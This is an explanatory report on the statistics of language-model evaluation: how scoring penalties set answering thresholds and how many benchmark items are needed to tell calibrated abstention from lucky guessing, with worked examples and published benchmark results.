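# How many evaluation items it takes to tell calibrated abstention from lucky guessing

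## What calibrated abstention and lucky guessing are

Calibrated abstention means answering a question when the chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk of an error, and declining otherwise. Lucky guessing means answering regardless of that chance and getting more questions right than expected. Language models do both. Evaluators usually compare models by giving each one the same questions and counting the results, and on a short set, a model that guesses at everything can get lucky and score higher than a model that abstains when it should. The number of questions needed to rule out luck as a plausible explanation depends on the scoring rule, the difficulty of the questions, the number of models compared and the quality of the grading.

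### One question, three kinds of reply

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. An item is a question of this kind, with one short correct answer. A reply can be correct, wrong, or an abstention such as "I don't know".

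A guess is an answer that a model gives despite a low chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work for general readers, puts the chance of blindly guessing a birthday at 1 in 365. Over a thousand birthdays, a model that always guesses would get about three right, and a scoreboard that counts only correct answers would rank it above a model that said "I don't know" each time. The three correct answers alone would not show that they were lucky guesses.

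*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts as an abstention any reply that refrains from directly answering, whether it says "I don't know" or only points out what is missing from the question. It tests models on questions that nobody could properly answer as written, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given. The items considered here do have correct answers, and the uncertainty is about whether the model can produce them.

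Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right at that confidence. If a calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them will be right. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. One that knows no birthdays, and gives each of its guesses a 1-in-365 chance, is perfectly calibrated. Models do have usable information about how likely their answers are to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% of a set of four-option questions right when it had to answer all of them. The probabilities it assigned to its chosen options, rescaled using a separate set of trials, closely tracked its error rate. When the model could then abstain, it did so more often where that confidence was low.

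Whether a model should answer an item depends on its confidence and on a threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. The scoring rule determines the threshold. For example, the net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of items. If a model has probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the numerator on average, and abstaining adds zero, so the threshold is one half. Calibrated abstention is answering exactly the items on which the true chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A model's coverage is the share of items it answers.

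### Two models with the same knowledge

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary Model A, which signals uncertainty correctly and never gives a false answer, and a Model B, which is similar but always guesses when unsure. A slightly less idealised pair is more useful for calculation. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and would give the same best answer to every item. That answer is right with probability 0.9 on the familiar half of the items and 0.3 on the obscure half. The calibrated model answers only the familiar items, while the guessing model also answers the obscure ones, which this report calls the gambled items.

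On a test of 50 items, half of them familiar, the two models would average the following results.

| | Calibrated model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 100% |
| Correct | 22.5 | 30 |
| Wrong | 2.5 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 25 | 0 |
| Correct, as a share of all items | 45% | 60% |
| Correct, as a share of items answered | 90% | 60% |
| Net score | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each answer the calibrated model gives has a 90% chance of being right, so about one in ten is wrong. The guessing model gets more items right in total but makes eight times as many errors. Which model scores higher depends on whether the scoring penalizes errors.

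OpenAI's results for two real models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, show a similar pattern. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the items, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini leads by two percentage points on correct answers, but its net score is much lower, at −0.51 against −0.04. The parallel with the imaginary pair is loose, because nobody has established that the two real models know the same things, and o4-mini may have known less. gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstention was also not well calibrated by this measure. It was right on fewer than half of the items it chose to answer, and it would have had a slightly higher net score if it had answered none.

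### How luck hides the difference

The figures in the table are averages over many hypothetical tests, but an evaluator sees only one. The two models give the same answers to the familiar items, so only the 25 gambled items affect the comparison. The guessing model gains by guessing if it gets more of them right than wrong, which means at least 13. If it has an independent 0.3 chance of getting each one right, the probability of that is about 1.7%.

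So luck rarely reverses the order on this test, but it does so more often if the obscure items are a little less obscure. If the chance of a correct guess is 0.45, guessing is still a mistake under the net score, because 0.45 is below the threshold of one half. Yet the guessing model now has about a 31% chance of getting 13 or more right, and so of outscoring the model with the better policy.

An evaluator who reads the individual replies will see that one model never abstains, but this doesn't show that the model was lucky. A model whose true chance of being right on those items was 52% would also be expected to get about 13 of 25, and it would have been right to answer them. The evaluator needs to know whether the true chance is above or below the threshold, and 25 outcomes give only a rough estimate of it.

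The standard error is the typical distance between the result on one sample of items and the result from an unlimited supply of similar items. In the original example, the guessing model's net score is lower by 0.20 on average, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.09, so the gap is a little over twice the standard error. With guesses at 0.45, the average gap shrinks to 0.05 while the standard error grows slightly, to 0.10, so the gap is only half the standard error. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

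A test can also rank the two models correctly without giving good evidence for the ranking. Under a common convention, a difference is accepted as real only if pure chance would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. For 25 gambled items, this requires a split of at least 18 to 7 in either direction, which a fair coin would produce about 4% of the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. When each guess has a 0.3 chance of being right, seven or fewer are right in about 51% of tests, so the power of the 50-item test is about one half. The calibrated model finishes ahead in 98% of tests, but the difference meets the 5% threshold in only about half. When each guess has a 0.45 chance, the power is about 7%, barely above the false alarm rate.

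### Knowledge, willingness and selection

A net score combines three easily confused properties of a model: knowledge, willingness to answer, and selection. Knowledge is how often the model's best answer is right, whether or not the model gives it. Coverage measures willingness to answer. Selection is how well the items the model answers match the items it would get right. The calibrated and guessing models have the same knowledge but differ in willingness. Comparing the calibrated model with one that has the same knowledge and coverage but chooses items at random isolates the effect of selection. Suppose this random model tosses a coin before each item and answers only on heads, which gives it 50% coverage. On 50 items it would average 15 right and 10 wrong, for a net score of 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the calibrated model and 0.20 for the guessing model.

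Psychologists worked out much of this distinction for human memory. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. The witness has reported 60% of the people present, and everything reported is true. Naming a fourth person who was not there would leave the 60% unchanged but lower the share of true statements to 75%. The two measures can differ only when people are free to withhold answers; if they must answer every question, both give the same number. In the experiments that Koriat and Goldsmith review, participants who would lose all their winnings for a single wrong answer were much more accurate than participants who would lose only as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a correct one. A quarter of the participants facing the larger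 penalty made no errors, but as a group they also gave fewer correct answers. They had adopted a stricter standard for volunteering answers, while their memories were unchanged.

Language models can shift in the same way, sometimes for trivial reasons. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on short-answer questions with a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding one line to the prompt, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, though the line could not have changed what the models knew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the company's tests before release, reports a milder shift. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions answered without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos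 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars, so the net score alone would not reveal the shift.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that selection can improve while knowledge stays fixed. Its experiment had Qwen3-14B propose an answer to each question, then compared two ways of deciding which answers to release, a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence and a separately trained selector. Both chose from the same proposed answers. Compared with the filter, the selector raised coverage on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Greater willingness to answer would not explain both changes, because a model that answers more by lowering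 its standard should make more errors per answer. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored below a policy of never answering.

Models with more knowledge are not reliably better at choosing which questions to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models that are now old and found that the more accurate ones abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training. OpenAI's summary gives a reason why knowledge might even make the choice harder. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) makes the related point that the informativeness of a model's confidence predicts the gain from using that confidence, but not the ceiling on the model's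 accuracy.

Signal detection theory measures selection and willingness separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies it to models that carry out tasks, some of which they should not do. Abstaining on such a task is a hit, and abstaining on a task the model should have done is a false alarm. Discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a higher c means the model is more willing to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and d′ only from 1.27 to 1.32, so the newer model was more willing to act but hardly better at judging when to. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both rose, d′ from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47.

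The number of items needed depends on which property is being compared. Willingness to answer is the easiest to compare because it requires no answer key. If each item is equally likely to be familiar or obscure, the calibrated model has one chance in 1,024 of answering the first ten without abstaining, so ten items are nearly always enough to tell it from the guessing model. Comparing knowledge takes more items, and the models must answer all of them. If one model would get 60% right and another 70%, the gap on 50 items is only about as large as its standard error.

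The number of items needed to measure selection depends on how often the model abstains, since an evaluator has to see both what it answers and what it declines. The guessing model never abstains, so no number of items will show whether it could have chosen well. Moon compared selection only where a model had at least 20 answers and 20 abstentions at a given threshold. At the 0.75 threshold, the versions of OLMo 3 in that study abstained on 48% to 70% of items and would reach that minimum in roughly 40 to 70 items. The versions of Tulu 3 abstained on 5% to 6% and would need between 330 and 400 items.

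## How the scoring rule sets the price of a guess

A score combines correct answers, errors and abstentions into one number. The weight on errors determines how sure a model should be before it answers. It therefore also determines which of two models with the same knowledge should rank higher.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. That beats the zero points for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which gives the threshold t:

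p > L/(1 + L) = t

Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points therefore correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input.

The average gain from answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), where p is the chance of being right and t is the threshold. A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average when errors carry no penalty. The same guess loses an average of 0.4 points under the net score and 1.8 points when the error penalty L is 3.

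Negative marks, which some human exams use, are one way to set a threshold. An evaluator can set the same threshold by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering then scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so answering is again the better choice when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the negative-marking scores of 1, 0 and −L. The two rules differ only in zero point and scale, so they rank any set of models in the same order. The conversion also multiplies the gap between two models and the standard error of that gap by the same number, so both rules need the same number of items.

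### The same two models under three rules

The order of the calibrated model and the guessing model depends on the penalty.

| Scoring rule | Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Calibrated model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Net score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Triple penalty | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Under accuracy, which counts only correct answers, the calibrated model cannot outscore the guessing model on a test of any length, because guesses can only add correct answers. On 50 items, the best it can do is tie, which happens only if all 25 guesses are wrong, a chance of about 1 in 7,500. For an evaluator who cares about errors, this ranking is wrong, and adding items only makes it more certain.

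The net score reverses the order, and the triple penalty widens the gap. At that penalty the guessing model also scores lower than a model that never answers, which would score zero under all three rules.

The two models tie when L is about 0.43, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.3, the chance that a guess is correct. Below that threshold, the guessing model has the better policy because the calibrated model abstains too often. The calibrated model's policy of answering only the familiar items is right for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9.

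The penalty also affects how clearly a test separates the pair. With 25 gambled items, the gap is 2.2 times its standard error under the net score and 4.9 times under the triple penalty, because raising L from 1 to 3 doubles the standard error but makes the gap four and a half times as large. The separation depends on the distance between the threshold and the chance that a guess is right. A harsher penalty can't simply replace more items, though, because it changes what the test measures. At a threshold of 0.75, guesses with a 0.7 chance of being right are hard to judge, just as guesses at 0.45 are under the net score.

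### Why accuracy rewards every guess

Most benchmarks report accuracy or something like it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which develops their 2025 paper, proves that abstaining is never the best reply under such binary grading. The proof assumes that a question has finitely many possible answers, that the grader accepts at least one of them, and that abstentions earn zero. However unsure a model is about which answer the grader will accept, at least one must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining.

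Kalai and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to replies that don't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies that may contain factual errors, so an honest abstention could score below a reply with invented facts.

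Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't make up for what accuracy misses, since a model can be perfectly calibrated and still answer every question wrong.

They also claim that accuracy scores keep models guessing because developers use the scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. The proof doesn't establish this, since it covers only what earns the highest score, not how strongly scores shape training. Ravikumar, who also wants benchmarks to change, addresses a fact that counts against the claim: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved their models' abstention through training for honesty, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. Ravikumar answers that such training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. That is plausible, but it implies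 that binary grading is an obstacle developers can partly overcome.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Evaluators have usually applied error penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which puts the scoring rule in the prompt. For the net score, the prompt would state that correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. For accuracy, it would state that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

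Even the version with no penalty can change a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without this instruction.

| | GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | o4-mini, no rule stated | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
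| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. When both models answer nearly every question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy is 1.6 points higher. So o4-mini led because it answered more questions, even though it was slightly less able to answer them correctly.

The figures also give a rough idea of how good GPT-5-mini's abstentions were. The instruction led it to answer another 62% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so declining them was the right policy for almost any penalty on wrong answers.

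The article's main case study tests a method for reducing errors in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the method returns the first answer; otherwise it abstains. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on four models that were then at or near the frontier, again using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They ran it with no rule stated and with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They stated each threshold as the credit an abstention would earn, because they found this easier to understand than a penalty. A small trial with penalties suggested similar performance.

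Each cell in the table below shows the score without the consistency check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
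| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt doesn't state the rule, the check lowers every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the net score rises for every model whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile.

Stating the rule also changes how the models answer. Without the check, stating it raises GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that errors carry no penalty raises its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, which suggests that the lower figure partly reflected caution. The gains depend on models acting on the rules they read, which Moon, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examine more directly.

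The gains in accuracy under a stated rule are weaker evidence for the proposal than they look. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The improvement of one or two percentage points comes from having a second attempt to choose from, so it doesn't show that a method that abstains can avoid losing accuracy.

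Every improvement in the table is statistically significant, even those of 0.01. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 4,326 questions, a gap of 0.01 in accuracy would be about as large as its standard error. Kalai and colleagues could detect a gap this small because they compared the scores question by question and the score without the check was an average over the same two responses that the check used.

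At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, the check still helped. Without it, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they didn't abstain nearly enough.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now uses a stated rule with no penalty for wrong answers. Since August 2026, its run of *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, has included an instruction that calls the test a guessing game and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI and its partner Generality Labs chose the wording after trying nine candidates on 12 models. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their accuracy figures were hardly comparable. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15%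 to under 1%. The change makes accuracy a better measure of knowledge, but it removes any evidence about when a model would choose to abstain.

A stated rule also makes a test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess too much when nobody mentions one.

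### One penalty or several

One objection to any fixed penalty is that errors do more harm in some settings than in others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ordering implies a penalty greater than zero but doesn't determine its size. The net score and the index of the AA-Omniscience benchmark both use a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half. That threshold is too low for medical advice and may be too high for brainstorming.

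Kalai and colleagues and Ravikumar both reply that evaluators should report results at several thresholds, so that readers can find the ranking that matches how harmful an error is to them. Ravikumar shows that varying the threshold alone covers every choice of points, provided that a correct answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention earns at least as much as an error. The threshold is the abstention's advantage over an error, divided by the correct answer's advantage over an error. If a hospital values a correct answer at 5, an abstention at 2 and an error at −10, the threshold is 12/15, or 0.8, and the ranking is the same as with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of 4 for an error.

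Ravikumar scores one set of replies repeatedly with different penalties. This costs nothing extra, but every score is calculated from the same two numbers, the share of correct answers and the share of errors. Kalai and colleagues instead give the model a new prompt for each threshold, so that it can change its replies. Their whole case study cost about $2,800.

In the running example, suppose another model with the same knowledge adjusts to the threshold stated in the prompt. It would answer everything when the threshold is below 0.3, only the familiar items between 0.3 and 0.9, and nothing above 0.9. It would score 0.60 under accuracy, 0.40 under the net score and 0.30 under the triple penalty. This matches the better of the original two models under each rule, which no fixed set of replies could do.

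Scoring fixed replies at several thresholds is still informative, as Ravikumar shows with published SimpleQA results for eight older models. OpenAI's o1-preview got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong, while Claude 3 Sonnet got 5.7% right and 19.3% wrong. At a penalty of 1, o1-preview ranks first of the eight and Claude 3 Sonnet fourth, but at a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first and o1-preview fifth. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 1.3, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.56.

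Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first because it answered only a quarter of the questions and so lost fewer points, not because it chose them well. Only 23% of its answers were right, against 47% for o1-preview. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight models at both penalties. Ravikumar notes that a model scores better than never answering only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold. In the running example, the guessing model does so up to a threshold of 0.6 and the calibrated one up to 0.9. Above those thresholds, a model may rank higher only because it answers less often, so Ravikumar wants abstention rates published next to the scores.

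### Scoring the confidence behind an answer

All of these rules treat a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike if both are correct. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that separates them on a single item. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question, with "I don't know" as an extra option. If c is the probability on the correct answer, w the total on the wrong answers and k the probability on "I don't know", the score in its basic form is

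(c − w)(1 − k)

The score ranges from −1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer to 1 for complete confidence in the right one, and full abstention scores 0. If a model puts no probability on abstaining, multiplying w by a penalty L gives the same threshold as before, L/(1 + L).

In one of Burns's examples, a model spreads its probability almost evenly and happens to favour the correct option, with 26% on it, 73% on the wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The net score would give this lucky guess a full point, but Burns's score gives it −0.47. A model with 96% on the correct option gets 0.92. Burns's score also depends on how the remaining probability is split between wrong answers and "I don't know". A model that chooses the correct answer with 40% on it scores −0.19 if it has 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know". It scores 0.12 if it has 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I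 don't know".

This extra detail is useful only if the model reports its true confidence, and the score doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one answer to a question with two options. If it reports 60% and 40%, it will average 0.04 points over many such questions. If it reports 100% for its preferred answer, it will average 0.20. The best strategy is to claim certainty whenever the true chance is above one half and to abstain when it is below. The net score already rewards this strategy, so training a model to maximize the probability-based score would erase the differences in confidence that the score is meant to measure.

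Burns accepts that the score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a model gets the best average result by reporting its true beliefs. Burns argues that benchmark questions have fixed answers, so a model has no true frequency to report, and that the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour. But a model can be only 60% sure of a fixed fact, which is different from being certain of it.

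Burns applied the score to six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, where the model's accuracy was 0.678. Scores near zero are hard to interpret because a model that splits its probability evenly between right and wrong answers scores zero, just as one that abstains does. The method needs the probability of every option, so an evaluator who sees only a model's written replies cannot use it.

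## How many items separate two models

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many items it needs from the average and variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single item. The variance measures how widely that difference scatters around its average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard sample-size formula for comparing two language models on the same items, and the running example is a simple case of it.

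### From one item to a sample size

Suppose the guessing model gambles on a share u of the items and each guess is right with probability p. Only these items affect the comparison. A correct guess puts the calibrated model 1 point behind, and a wrong one puts it L points ahead. Averaged over all items, the calibrated model's lead δ is

δ = u[L(1 − p) − p] = u(t − p)/(1 − t)

where the last step replaces L with t/(1 − t). The variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average:

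variance = u[p + L²(1 − p)] − δ²

On a test of n items, the standard error of the lead is the square root of variance/n. A two-sided test at the 5% level accepts a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that cutoff in 80% of tests, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

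n = 2.8² × variance/δ² = 7.84 × variance/δ²

In the running example, u is 0.5. Under the net score, t is 0.5 and L is 1, so the lead is 0.5 − p.

| Chance that a guess is right (p) | Lead per item (δ) | Variance | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 90 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.4975 | 1,560 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.4999 | 39,200 |

The variance hardly changes from row to row. The required number of items grows because the lead shrinks. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so a lead one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many items. In the last row, guessing lowers the model's score by only one point per hundred items, and few evaluators would pay for 39,000 items to detect that. The figures assume unrelated items, correct grading and two models chosen in advance. Related items, grading errors or a larger field of models would increase the number of items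 required.

The test also needs more items when the guessing model gambles less often. If it gambled on only a tenth of the items, with the same 0.3 chance of being right, the test would need about 480 items instead of 90, because most items would contribute nothing to the comparison.

For a test of fixed length, the same formula gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference the test would detect with 80% power. With half the items gambled, this difference is about 0.26 for a 50-item test, so the test is adequate only if guesses are right less than 24% of the time. A test with 1,000 items can detect the fault when guesses are right 44% of the time, and SimpleQA, with 4,326 items, can detect it when they are right 47% of the time.

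*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, reports that the smallest accuracy gap it can detect at the stricter 1% level is about 3.42√(d/n), where d is the share of items on which two systems disagree and n is the number of items. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the 322 items on average, which makes the smallest detectable gap 3.6 percentage points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, which is below that limit.

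### Why the size of the penalty cancels

Raising the error penalty widens the gap between the two models, as the triple penalty did, but it also makes the scores noisier. On a gambled item, the difference between the models is either −1 or L. These values are 1 + L apart, which equals 1/(1 − t), so the variance on gambled items is p(1 − p)/(1 − t)². The average lead on gambled items is (t − p)/(1 − t). When the variance is divided by the square of the lead, the factor (1 − t)² cancels:

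gambled items needed ≈ 7.84 × p(1 − p)/(t − p)²

The penalty therefore affects power only through the threshold it sets.

| Chance that a guess is right | Threshold 0.5 (L = 1) | Threshold 0.75 (L = 3) | Threshold 0.9 (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 41 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 776 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 41 | 659 | 41 |

These counts include only gambled items. In the bottom row, guessing raises the expected score at a threshold of 0.5, so the test would detect that the calibrated model is too cautious. Choosing items by difficulty changes the chance that a guess is right, and therefore which row applies.

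Dividing 41 by one half gives 82 items in total, slightly fewer than the 90 calculated earlier. The larger figure allows for the number of obscure items to vary when an evaluator draws the test at random. Written out in full, the requirement is

n = (7.84/u) × [p(1 − p)/(t − p)² + 1 − u]

The extra term, 1 − u, adds about eight items in the running example, whatever the penalty. An evaluator who makes exactly half of the items obscure can leave the term out.

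The cancellation also simplifies the test. Instead of comparing total scores, an evaluator can check whether the guessing model's share of correct answers on the gambled items is convincingly below the threshold. Under the net score, this is the same as McNemar's test, the usual method for paired right-or-wrong results, which checks whether each model wins half of the items where the two differ. At a threshold of 0.75, the evaluator has to compare the share with 75% instead. McNemar's test would give the wrong answer there, because a model whose guesses are right 60% of the time gets more of these items right than wrong but still loses points.

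### Where the normal approximation fails

The formula approximates the number of correct guesses with a normal distribution. An exact binomial calculation shows how much this matters in the smallest case, where the model gambles on half of 90 items and so makes 45 guesses. The guessing model fails the exact test at the 5% level if 15 or fewer guesses are right. When each guess has a 0.3 chance of being right, this happens in 75% of tests, not 80%.

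Power first reaches 80% at 98 items. It then falls to 78% at 100, because the number of guesses rises from 49 to 50 while the cutoff stays at 17. It stays above 80% only from 108 items onward. So the exact answer for this case is roughly 100 to 110 items, not 90.

Much of the shortfall arises because the formula uses the actual variance of the guesses, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, throughout, while the test's cutoff depends on the variance at break-even, 0.25. Using each variance where it applies raises the requirement from 82 to 93 items when exactly half are obscure. When the guesses have a 0.45 chance of being right, the same correction adds less than 1%.

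The approximation is worst when the formula gives a very small number of items. At a threshold of 0.75 and a 0.3 chance that a guess is correct, it gives eight gambled items, but an exact test on eight has only 55% power, and reaching 80% power takes ten. For birthdays, where a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance, the formula gives less than a tenth of a gambled item under the net score. But a two-sided test at the 5% level can't produce a significant result with fewer than six, because a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row more than 5% of the time.

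Exact tests can require more items than approximate ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version's false alarm rate seldom exceeded 3%, although the nominal rate was 5%. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the exact version needed 49 pairs on average, against 42 for the normal approximation. The approximation's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never higher than 5.37%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It needed 43 pairs, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. With 45 guesses in the running example, however, all three versions have the same cutoff, so switching tests would not recover the missing power.

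Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, are more pessimistic about the normal approximation. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and intervals for paired comparisons also missed the true difference too often on small tests. The two findings are compatible because they concern different methods. Bowyer and colleagues studied intervals whose width depends on a variance estimated from the sample, which can shrink to zero if a model gets every item right. Fagerland and colleagues defend a test that uses the number of disagreements instead.

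With a few hundred items, the choice of method matters much less. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated tests of 500 items and found that five methods all had false alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The exact test still had slightly less power than the normal approximation (76% against 79%). For the running example, it is reasonable to plan with the formula when it gives hundreds of gambled items and to check smaller designs with the binomial distribution.

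### Why both models should answer the same items

In a paired comparison, the evaluator gives both models the same items and takes the difference in their scores on each one. If the evaluator drew separate items for each model, one might get more familiar items than the other, and this luck would add to the noise. The variance of the difference would then be the sum of the two models' variances. Under the net score, when guesses have a 0.3 chance of being right, that sum is 1.30 (0.34 for the calibrated model plus 0.96 for the guessing model), compared with 0.46 for the paired comparison. Each model would need about 255 separate items, instead of 90 shared ones. When guesses have a 0.45 chance, each would need about 3,820 separate items, instead of 1,560 shared ones.

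In general, the paired variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two models' scores on an item. The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, and the more alike they are, the more pairing saves. Kotawala checked this on 40 comparisons between older open models and found that the paired design needed fewer items every time, by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.4, with a median of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.

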